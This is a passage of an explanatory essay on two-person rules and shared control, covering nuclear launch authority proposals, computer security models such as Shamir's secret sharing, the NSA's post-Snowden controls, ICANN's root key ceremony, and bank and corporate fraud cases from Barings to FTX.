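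The president can also keep dismissing officers who refuse the order until a replacement complies. In peacetime, several dismissals in a row would probably alert Congress, the cabinet and the press before the last one took effect. In a war, when communications are already restricted, the dismissals might attract less attention.

### Who would give the second approval

Most reform proposals apply only to first strikes, where there is time for a second approval, and differ mainly in who would give it. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require approval from Congress. Representative Scott Peters proposed that the defense secretary certify to Congress that the order is valid and lawful. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defense secretary to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general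 to certify that it is lawful, except when the country is under attack.

| Proposal | Who must approve or certify | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | No |
| Peters | Defense secretary | Yes |
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general, or people they designate | Yes |

The president's power to dismiss officials matters most for the certification plans. On October 20, 1973, around the time Hering asked his question, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that night. The refusals caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon, but an outcry after a nuclear launch would come too late to recall the missiles.

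Certification would still do some good. Two more people would learn of the order, and the attorney general would have to put a legal opinion in writing. Officers would also have a definite rule to rely on. Betts and Waxman object that a safeguard depending on military disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable. Under a certification law, an officer could refuse an order because it lacked the certificates, without having to judge the president's reasons.

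Congress is the more independent approver, but a vote takes time and would expose the plan to the enemy. Knight-Boyle also raises constitutional objections, because the president is commander in chief and has wide discretion once a war is under way. Presidents have often used force without a declaration of war, and lawyers disagree about the limits of that power.

*Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (Markey, 2025), an amendment proposed for the annual defense bill, would bar the government from spending money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. It defines a first-use strike as one launched before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The wording leaves unclear whether missiles still in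 flight would count as a strike. If they did not, the amendment would in effect forbid a launch on warning.

The exception also relies on two officials whom the president can dismiss, as Trump dismissed the chairman, General Charles Brown, in February 2025. But these officials would have to confirm an event rather than give an opinion. A compliant attorney general could probably find an argument that a strike was lawful. An official would find it much harder to falsely confirm that a nuclear weapon had exploded, since the command center's own sensors would show otherwise.

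The defense secretary is the usual candidate for the second person in a general two-person rule at the top. Knight-Boyle objects that the secretary is unelected and owes the job to the president. The vice president and the speaker of the House would meet both objections, because they hold elected office and the president can't dismiss them. They might still be hard to reach. Accepting approval from either one would ease that problem, but a president refused by one could then ask the other. The vice president would also usually be the president's political ally.

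Other proposals would keep the president's sole authority but give the president more time. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert and end the option to launch on warning. Weaver replies that the Minuteman guidance system often fails to restart after a shutdown, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. Another plan would let the president decide during an attack but delay the launch until a set time. This would leave time to discover a false alarm, though Dumbacher expects the armed forces to resist the plan because of its effect on deterrence.

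Other nuclear states divide the decision differently. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Parliament can remove a prime minister by a simple majority vote, which is easier than impeaching a president but still far too slow to stop a launch. Pakistan gives the decision to a committee, the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs and whose members include senior ministers and military chiefs. The prime minister can dismiss the ministers, but the army overthrew prime ministers in 1977 and 1999, so its chiefs are probably a real check on the prime minister. The army's power also makes civilian control, which Truman wanted sole authority to protect, much weaker.

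### Congress and the Iran war in 2026

The war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026, made the argument over first use urgent. On April 7, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in. The threat did not mention nuclear weapons, and Trump had told the UN General Assembly the year before that "we just can't ever use them". But the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) took remarks by Vice President Vance as a hint that the United States might use them, and called on Congress to ban first use in all circumstances.

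In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) asked Hering's question about Trump in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. They argued that he showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons, and looked to senior officials as well as Congress to prevent it. The officials can act within minutes, but the president can dismiss them.

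Congress tried to restrain the wider war. In June, on the fourth attempt, the House voted 215 to 208 to direct Trump to seek authorization for the operations in Iran, according to *House votes for first time to halt Iran war* (Shkolnikova, 2026). The Senate followed by 50 to 48. But the resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). A binding law against first use would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. If the same number of members voted, an override would take 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate. The president cannot dismiss Congress, but he can use the veto to make it much harder for Congress to create this check.

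Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of war, testified that the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president (Klippenstein, *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, September 2026). He said the purpose was deterrence and an effective response to a nuclear contingency. On October 30, more than 200 groups appealed to Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026).

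## Shared control in computer systems, from 1975

Two locks 12 feet apart enforced the two-person rule on a Minuteman crew. On a computer, a program can enforce the rule by refusing a command until two people have approved it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave designers the principle behind such programs, which they called separation of privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than one with a single key, because different people, programs or organizations can each hold a key. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information. They credited the British computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applied to computers.

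Separation of privilege is broader than a two-person rule because one person can hold both keys. Someone who logs in with a password and a code from their phone has used two keys. Requiring the code stops a thief who has only the password, but not the account's owner. For a two-person rule, the program must also check that two different people approved, though it can only compare their accounts.

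Many of the most widely used commercial systems of 1975 could not keep a determined user out of any file. Saltzer and Schroeder described how a more advanced system could let users modify a file only if two of them agreed. The file's owner would write a small set of programs to count the approvals, and the computer would let only those programs access the file. This depends on another of their principles, that the system must check every access to every object. Otherwise, an administrator might open the file by some other route without the approvals.

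A harder problem is finding out whether an imaginary user, O'Hara, could ever read a certain file. This requires checking whether O'Hara has permission now, can change the permissions, can change who may change them, and so on. A chief executive might have none of these permissions and still get the file by ordering an administrator to open it.

### Clark and Wilson's rules for business data

Early research on computer security served mostly military customers, who wanted to keep secrets. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, and that bookkeepers already had a method for preventing both. Their model turned segregation of duties into rules that software could apply.

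In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important records, such as account balances, only by running approved programs, which make only valid changes. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records. At a company that buys supplies, for example, one employee might place the order, another record the delivery, and a third authorize the payment. An employee who could do all three could order from a fictitious company and pay the invoice. The list prevents this by letting each employee run only one of the three programs.

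Clark and Wilson also restricted the person who writes the list. Anyone who certifies a program or decides who may run it may not run it themselves, so a manager who controls the payment permissions cannot also make payments. This rule limits a dishonest administrator, but it is a much weaker check on a leader who can instruct both the administrator and the payment clerk.

That October, government agencies and professional societies met in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

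Fixed lists can be awkward in a small office, where the same clerk may have to enter payments one day and approve them the next. Under dynamic separation of duty, any clerk may do either job, but the computer stops clerks from approving payments they entered themselves. Nash and Poland gave a commercial example of a dynamic policy that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not implement by themselves. They also described a widely used product that separated duties in financial transactions, although it met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

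Letting any clerk approve also gives a dishonest clerk, or a leader, more people to ask for an improper approval. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the participants at random, so that conspirators could work together only by luck. If two of ten clerks are conspiring and the computer draws two clerks for each payment, it will draw that pair on average once in 45 payments. Random selection also keeps a leader from searching for a willing co-signer, provided that the computer picks the co-signer and a refusal is final. This protection is lost if the leader can cancel a refused request and submit it again.

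### Shamir's secret sharing

A program that counts approvals is reliable only if the people who can alter it are trustworthy. The cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to enforce the required number of people mathematically, by dividing a secret, such as the key that decrypts a file, into shares. People who hold too few shares lack the information needed to work out the secret, whatever software they use.

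*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme gives each person a point on a curve instead of a set of keys.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person making the shares picks a random number, here 3, and writes the line

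f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder receives one point on the line:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | (1, 8) |
| 2 | 5 + 6 = 11, remainder 0 | (2, 0) |
| 3 | 5 + 9 = 14, remainder 3 | (3, 3) |

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Suppose holders 1 and 2 meet. The value goes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so the slope is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, which is the secret.

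Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. The share (1, 8) shows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8 modulo 11. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, 6 with a slope of 2, or 0 with a slope of 8. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was random, all 11 are equally likely, however fast the holder's computer is. Real systems use a far larger number in place of 11, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

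To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and each additional required holder adds another power of x. With five shares and a threshold of three, the organization can lose any two shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

An organization can also issue new shares without changing the secret. If it replaces the slope of 3 with 7, the new shares are (1, 1), (2, 8) and (3, 4). Someone who combines the old share (1, 8) with the new share (2, 8) gets a slope of 0 and the wrong secret, 8. However, two former employees who kept their old shares can still recover 5. To shut them out, the organization has to change the secret.

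The basic scheme also depends on the holders being honest with each other, as Tompa and Woll showed in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*. In the example, suppose holder 1 submits 9 instead of 8. Combined with holder 2's share, this gives a slope of 2 and an apparent secret of 7. Holder 1 knows that adding 1 to the share added 2 to the answer, and subtracts 2 to get the true secret, while holder 2 gets the wrong one. Tompa and Woll's small modification to the scheme prevents this.

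The mathematics fixes how many shares it takes to recover the secret, but the organization decides who gets them. The person who chooses the secret and distributes the shares, called the "dealer" in Stinson's textbook *Cryptography*, can choose loyal holders, give one person several shares or keep a copy of the secret. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its checks digitally, it takes three shares to produce a signature. Each ordinary executive gets one share, each vice president two and the president three. A dishonest executive needs help to forge a check, but the president can sign alone.

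Stinson gives an example from a 1992 report in *Time*, in which control of Russia's nuclear weapons required two of three parties: the president, the defense minister and the defense ministry. The president appoints the defense minister, so those two parties were not fully independent of each other.

Someone also has to look after the machine that combines the shares. Shamir's check-signing device briefly assembles the company's key, then destroys it. He pointed out that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret. But a technician could modify it to save the key the next time three executives used it, so it would still need protection against tampering.

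### The NSA's rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden had a technician's access as a contractor in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in 2016 that the contractor behind the 2013 leaks took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Newspapers began publishing stories based on them in June 2013.

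General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House Select Intelligence Committee on June 18, 2013 that misuse by a system administrator was "a huge problem". Administrators run the networks and set up the auditing, so they may be able to interfere with the records that would expose them. About 1,000 administrators had such access, most of them contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Alexander said the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and a way to block people from taking information out of its systems.

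By July, the NSA had locked its server rooms and required two people to enter them. Alexander warned that the change would take time, CBS News reported, because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix and some small ones had only one administrator. Security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called the rule effective but expensive, and noted that the Navy had adopted a similar one after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, he wrote that two-person control can double personnel costs and that the best defense is to trust fewer people. Alexander was also trying to do this, by cutting the number of administrators by 90%.

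The rule could plausibly have stopped Snowden, or at least exposed him sooner. Copying so many documents over nine months would have given a partner many chances to notice. To use invented figures, if the copying took 50 sessions and a partner had a 5% chance of noticing something wrong in each, the partner would have had a 92% chance of noticing at least once. The rule would have been less effective with a partner who shared his views, or against an employee copying documents that their ordinary job allowed them to read.

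The NSA had difficulty putting the rule into practice. The Inspector General found in 2016 that the agency had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centers. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, so anyone who entered the room could reach the machines. The agency could not document how many privileged users it had before the leak, and the number rose after it made them reapply for access. The NSA had nevertheless told Congress in 2015 that it had completed 34 of its 40 security measures. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's own inspector general was still finding data centers without proper two-person controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) repeated the finding eight years after the leak.

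Even a perfect two-person rule would not have restrained the agency's authorized programs, which were what Snowden objected to. The documents revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and intercepting some US internet traffic. Alexander testified that the administration, Congress and the courts had approved the programs. Administrators who ran them were not breaking the rules, so a second administrator would have had no violation to report. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) complained that the agency had made leaking harder instead of collecting less.

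In the phone records program, an analyst who wanted to search for a number needed approval from one of 22 people at the NSA, and the agency approved fewer than 300 numbers in the period it described to the committee. This rule restrained analysts. The check on the agency's leaders was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which had to renew the order for collecting the records every 90 days. The court was independent of the NSA, which could not dismiss its judges. But the judges worked in secret and ordinarily heard only from the government, so there was usually no opposing party to challenge what the agency told them.

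In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures had made the bulk collection of phone records public, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress voted to end it. Members of the House committee argued that the leak had shown terrorists how American intelligence works. Whatever the harm, a two-person rule that prevented the leak would also have prevented, or at least delayed, the public challenge to the program.

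### Code review and approval of dangerous commands

The most common form of shared control in software companies today is code review. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads it, and the system adds it to the shared code only after the colleague approves. Reviewers mostly look for mistakes, but review also makes it harder for one programmer to insert a back door. This protection works only if the company also checks that the software it runs has been reviewed, because a programmer who can put software directly onto the company's servers can bypass review.

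*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes the company's controls on both code and administrators' actions. Google requires code to be reviewed and verifies that the software on its servers comes from reviewed code. For sensitive actions by administrators, it uses multi-party authorization, in which a tool holds the request until another authorized person approves it. If one central team manages everyone's workstations, an attacker who takes over the team's management system could make a request from one machine and approve it from another, so Google also requires approval from a separately secured mobile device. For emergencies, the book describes a "breakglass" procedure that bypasses the normal controls, and advises companies to restrict it tightly and review each use.

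Under NIST's control catalog, organizations can require dual authorization for computer commands, and also for deleting backups, moving or deleting audit records, and changing selected parts of a system. The last two matter most for protecting the rule itself, because an administrator acting alone then cannot easily delete the logs to hide a violation or change the system to switch the rule off. Each organization decides which commands and components to cover. None of these controls is in the standard set that NIST prescribes for federal systems, even for systems where a failure would do the most damage, so an agency has to choose to add them.

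Who can change the policy varies by system. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, a project's administrators can require reviews, but they can bypass the requirement themselves unless they have turned that exception off. They can also turn it back on. A more careful company stores its approval policy as code, so that changing the policy also requires a review. The company then faces the O'Hara problem again, because it must protect the list of people who may approve such a change.

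Protecting every layer this way can prevent any single engineer from weakening the rule. Some AI developers have since adopted similar controls for their model weights. But the engineers who can approve a policy change all work for the same company, and its leadership can tell two of them to make the change. The software will record two valid approvals. That record may help an investigator later if someone outside the leadership can read it.

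### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system gives some of the required keys to outsiders. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forges an answer can send users to a fake site, so many parts of the system attach digital signatures to their answers. Computers check each signature against a key authenticated by a higher level, up to a single root key at the top.

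ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, manages the root key and keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for a coming period. Under the arrangement that began in 2010, each site has seven "crypto officers" from the internet community, and at least three must take part in each ceremony there. They may not work for ICANN or for Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, which is the list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. Each officer carries a key to a safe-deposit box at the site. The boxes hold the cards that activate the signing device, which needs three of them to turn on. ICANN's staff follow a published script, and anyone can watch the ceremony online.

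ICANN's chief executive cannot order these officers to attend or threaten their salaries. The ceremony cannot go ahead in the normal way at a site if at least five of its seven officers refuse, so blocking both sites requires at least ten of the 14 to refuse. The outsiders can therefore stop ICANN from using the key in an ordinary ceremony for an improper purpose, such as signing a fraudulent set of working keys. They can also see whether the staff depart from the script and report it publicly.

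Their veto would have no immediate effect, because signatures from earlier ceremonies remain valid until they expire. If the officers kept refusing past that date, computers that check signatures would start rejecting answers from the root, which would cut their users off from much of the internet. The officers could hardly use this threat in an ordinary dispute with ICANN, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

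ICANN also selects the officers and can replace them, and it controls the buildings, the safes and the devices. ICANN's leaders could have the boxes drilled open, though it would be hard to hide this from the staff, the auditors and the officers at the next ceremony. In April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept the officers from traveling, several of them sent their keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of the usual three. The officers had consented, and the ceremony was still public, but for that day ICANN's employees physically held everything they needed to use the root key.

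The crypto officers have no say over the contents of the root zone. At the ceremony, they help sign Verisign's working keys, which Verisign then uses to sign the root zone each day without them. If ICANN made a bad decision about who should run a country's domain, the change would be published with a valid signature, and no officer would have had a chance to refuse.

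## Rogue traders and frauds run by executives, from 1995

Fraud cases give better evidence about two-person rules than nuclear launches or computer keys. Frauds are common, their losses are financial, and the largest ones lead to inquiries and trials that establish who could have objected and what they did instead. In some cases, one employee deceived a bank whose managers would have stopped him if they had noticed, while in others the managers ordered the fraud.

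### What bank supervisors require

Bank supervisors in many countries ask for similar controls. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* (2018) requires banks to apply the "four-eyes" principle, which includes segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. A bank must separate the work of bringing in business from payments, reconciliation and accounting. Its board or audit committee must review the controls at least once a year.

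In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Custody of fiduciary assets* (1996) requires a national bank to keep trust clients' assets in joint custody and separate from its own. The OCC expects the bank to split its staff between a front office, which generally authorizes transactions, and a back office, which carries them out.

Unlike a second signature, compulsory leave works by keeping an employee away from the job. Many frauds need daily attention, because the thief has to intercept a query or move a false entry before somebody reconciles the account. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), which updates a letter from 1996, the Federal Reserve therefore expects banks to make employees in sensitive positions stay away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The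 bank should cut off the employee's remote access and make sure nobody carries out the employee's instructions during the absence. Most important, somebody else must do the employee's daily work, since a replacement is likely to notice anything odd.

The guidance also covers people who can influence or cause a transaction, which includes managers as well as clerks. But managers can waive the requirement. They are supposed to document each waiver and tell the internal auditors, which leaves a record of who was excused from taking a holiday.

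### One payment, step by step

Suppose a bank manages a trust and has to pay $200,000 to one of its beneficiaries. An officer in the front office decides that the terms of the trust allow the payment and authorizes it. A back-office clerk checks the authorization and the beneficiary's account number against the file, then enters the payment. A second back-office employee compares the entry with the authorization and releases the money. Later, an accountant who can neither enter nor release payments reconciles the trust's records with the statement for the account the money came from. Internal auditors may examine the payment months afterward.

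An officer who invents a beneficiary cannot send the money, and the clerk may find that the name is not in the file. If the clerk substitutes a friend's account number, the employee who releases the payment should see that it does not match. The clerk and that employee could steal the money together, but the accountant would then have a payment that nobody in the front office had authorized.

A manager in charge of all four people can commit the fraud more easily. The manager can tell the clerk that the paperwork will follow, tell the second employee that the payment is urgent, and ask the accountant to leave the discrepancy open until the end of the month. Each request sounds routine, and none of the four needs to know about the fraud. If the four report to different managers, this is harder, because only someone very senior can instruct them all.

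### Barings, 1995

Nick Leeson ran the futures business in Singapore for Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. He was supposed to earn small, fairly safe profits from price differences between the Singapore and Japanese exchanges. Instead, he bet heavily on Japanese markets and hid his losses in account 88888, which he had opened on the pretext of recording minor trading errors.

Barings had separate people for trading and settlement, but Leeson also directly managed the back-office clerks who settled his trades (Zawya, 2006). He was a fairly junior figure in London, but in Singapore he belonged to the leadership, because he could instruct the people who might have exposed him. Zawya's analysis of the bank's controls concludes that one person should be responsible for both trading and settlement only at the highest possible level of a bank.

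In 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned managers in London that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both offices, and recommended taking some of his duties away. The managers did not act in time. They also kept sending Singapore large sums to cover deposits at the exchange, without matching the money to the trades that supposedly required it. Anyone in London who had done so could have discovered the fraud without the help of Leeson's clerks.

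At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were just over £200 million, which The Independent judged Barings could still have survived. Leeson then increased his bets. The Kobe earthquake in January 1995 unsettled the Japanese market, and within two months the losses had roughly quadrupled. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* puts the final figure at £827 million. Leeson fled Singapore on February 23, and administrators took over three days later, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

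Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the collapse appeared to be "a specific incident unique to Barings", centered on one rogue trader. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes this remark and adds that Leeson served four years of a six-and-a-half-year sentence for fraud and forgery. Lord Eatwell, an opposition economist who had studied the same official inquiry, told the House of Lords that it also blamed "a total management failure" (Hansard, 1995). Eatwell's reading fits the facts better, because a bank cannot guarantee that it will never hire a dishonest trader, but the managers could have put someone other than Leeson in charge of the settlement staff as soon as the auditors warned them.

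Supervisors turned the lesson into written rules. The Federal Reserve issued guidance on compulsory leave in 1996. In 1998, the Basel Committee, through which national bank supervisors agree on common standards, published a framework for internal controls that made segregation of duties one of its principles. National regulators drew on that framework in their own rulebooks, including the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* (2012).

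### Société Générale, 2008

Société Générale, one of the largest French banks, separated trading from the checks on it, as Barings had not. Jérôme Kerviel traded in Paris, while staff who reported to other managers confirmed his trades, checked his reported profits and monitored his risk. The bank still lost €4.9 billion on his trades in January 2008.

Kerviel had worked in the middle office, which supports and checks the traders, before he became a trader in 2005. He therefore knew what the controllers looked at and when. His job was to hold pairs of trades that nearly canceled each other out. Instead, he built up a position of about €50 billion in stock index futures, more than the bank's market value, and entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset it. For the fictitious trades, he chose types that the bank would not try to confirm for days or weeks, and he canceled them before it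 did. When a controller asked about an anomaly, he gave an explanation, sometimes supported by a forged email.

The bank's inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading. They found that the controllers had generally followed their procedures but had seldom checked whether Kerviel's explanations were true. Different people handled different alerts, and nobody reviewed them together. Unlike Leeson's clerks, these controllers were independent of the trader they checked, who could not dismiss them or give them orders. They failed because they relied on Kerviel for the information they needed to check him.

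In January 2008, Société Générale's controllers questioned a very large exposure to a small German broker. Kerviel changed his story and named a larger bank as the other party to the trades. Société Générale exposed the fraud by asking that bank, which knew nothing about the trades.

Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The French courts rejected this defense. The trial court convicted him in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion, but in 2016 an appeals court cut the sum to €1 million because the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss.

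France's banking regulator fined Société Générale €4 million. Kerviel had told investigators that he took only four days off in 2007 and that this should have alerted his managers. In 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors issued guidelines under which traders should spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their desks, unable to value their own positions. Bahrain's 2012 rules also call for two weeks of leave and suggest that banks track every case in which a manager overrides a control.

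### Two sets of credentials at Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Leeson and Kerviel both had to deceive other people. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016 bypassed its staff by breaking into its network. The bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment instructions through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. A bank can require one operator to create a SWIFT message and another to approve it. The thieves obtained valid operators' credentials, which let them create, approve and send messages without involving anyone who worked at Bangladesh Bank.

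The thieves sent the New York Fed 35 instructions to move a total of $951 million, and the messages looked properly authorized. Their software deleted records of the messages and interfered with the printer that normally produced a paper copy of each transfer. Staff in Dhaka found the printer out of order the next morning and took it for an ordinary fault. The thieves had timed the attack so that weekends in Dhaka and New York, and then a public holiday in the Philippines, would delay the response.

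Five of the payments, worth $101 million, went through. Of this, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was recovered after a bank handling the transfer noticed that "foundation" was misspelled in the recipient's name. The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and much of it disappeared into casinos. The New York Fed held back the remaining 30 payments, partly by luck. The address of the Manila bank branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions, and the match triggered a closer look.

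The four-eyes principle depends on two people looking at each payment, but the software at Bangladesh Bank could establish only that someone had supplied the right credentials, so a payment could go through without anyone there looking at it. A third approver would have made little difference if that person had logged in through the same compromised network, since the thieves could have stolen that password too. It would have helped more to send each request to an approver on a separately secured device, or to have the New York Fed telephone a known official before paying such unusual sums, because the thieves would then have had to fool a person.

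SWIFT responded with mandatory security controls, including separation of duties and a second form of proof at login. From 2017, its customers had to declare each year whether they met the controls.

### WorldCom, 2000 to 2002

In each of these bank cases, the directors would have stopped the fraud if they had understood it. At WorldCom, an American telephone company, the fraud began with the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan.

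WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other telephone companies to carry its calls. By late 2000, these costs were too high for the company to earn the profits that investors expected. To make them look smaller, Sullivan ordered his staff to reduce the reported line costs by $828 million, drawing on money that the company had set aside for other bills. The order passed through the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, to two accountants on Yates's staff, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand.

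Vinson and Normand told Yates that this was wrong, but they made the entries. Both considered resigning. Sullivan met with them and compared the company to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air. He said he wanted to land the planes first, and after that they could leave if they still wished to. He also assured them they would not be asked to do this again. Both stayed, and in April 2001 they were ordered to treat $771 million of line costs as an investment, which spread the expense over many years and raised the current profit. They made those entries too, and more in later quarters.

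At least four people under Sullivan knew that the entries had no proper basis and could have refused. Requiring another signature from their department would have added another person who worked under Sullivan. An objection from outside the department also had little effect. Steven Brabbs, a finance executive in London, questioned an entry that headquarters had made in his division's accounts and raised it with Arthur Andersen, the company's outside auditor. Myers later ordered him to stop meeting with Andersen.

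Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, exposed the fraud in 2002. Her team searched the accounting system, partly at night to avoid attention, and found large transfers without supporting documents. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper depended on him for much of her department's administration, but she could also report to the board's audit committee, and she took the evidence to its chairman. The board dismissed Sullivan, and in June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs. The total eventually reached about $11 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy that July.

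Vinson, Normand, Yates, Myers and Sullivan pleaded guilty to fraud. A judge sentenced Vinson to five months in prison, although she had acted on orders and had objected. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, received 25 years. The threat of prosecution gives an accountant in Vinson's position a strong reason to refuse, but losing the job is a more immediate threat.

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within weeks of the bankruptcy. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to personally certify the accounts. It also puts independent directors in charge of hiring the outside auditor and receiving complaints about accounting, and protects employees who report fraud. As well as adding approvers, the law strengthened the route that Cooper had used to get around Sullivan.

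### FTX, 2019 to 2022

Customers of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, deposited money to trade. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX's software normally closed a customer's positions automatically before losses could exceed the customer's collateral. In 2019, engineers added a setting that let Alameda's account fall below zero, and they exempted its positions from automatic closure. Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion, far more than any other customer's.

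The two senior colleagues who changed the code could have refused. Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, testified that Bankman-Fried told him and Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, to build these privileges for Alameda. A code review rule would probably have changed nothing, because both engineers were carrying out Bankman-Fried's wishes and each could have approved the other's work. The change had an innocent explanation at first, since Alameda traded constantly to keep the market active and might briefly need credit. Alameda later used the arrangement to spend billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers.

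Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda day to day, could also have refused. She testified that she had sent lenders misleading balance sheets at Bankman-Fried's direction. Singh said that he grasped the size of the shortfall in September 2022 and confronted Bankman-Fried about it, but he stayed at the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that staff at an American subsidiary had found Alameda's special treatment in the code earlier, months before the collapse, and had told their manager, who raised it with Singh, one of the people who had built the feature.

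Outsiders exposed the fraud. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that the firm depended heavily on a token FTX had created. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he would sell his holdings of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on November 11. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing.

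John Ray, the executive who took over, had also managed the remains of Enron, and said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, so an engineer who wanted to report concerns above Bankman-Fried had no equivalent of WorldCom's audit committee. Wang, Singh and Ellison pleaded guilty and testified against him, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

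### Management override in auditing standards

Sullivan's orders to his accountants were a case of management override. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American auditing standard on fraud, describes how managers can falsify the accounts themselves, order employees to do it, or ask for their help.

Auditors elsewhere mostly follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, treats management override as a risk in every company, though the level of risk varies. Good controls do not remove the risk, because managers need the power to approve exceptions, correct the books and direct the accounting staff, and they can use that power to override the controls.

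The standard also warns that managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. An auditor who needed a specific reason for suspicion before testing would probably look too late, and would have to judge the honesty of people who may be skilled at appearing honest. The IAASB therefore requires certain tests whatever the auditor thinks of the managers. Auditors must examine entries in the company's ledger, including some made at the end of the reporting period. They must compare past estimates with actual results to check for bias in managers' judgments. They must also ask whether large, unusual transactions make business sense. WorldCom's accountants made their false entries after a quarter had ended, in huge amounts and with almost no supporting documents, so a competent test of ledger entries had a good chance of finding them.

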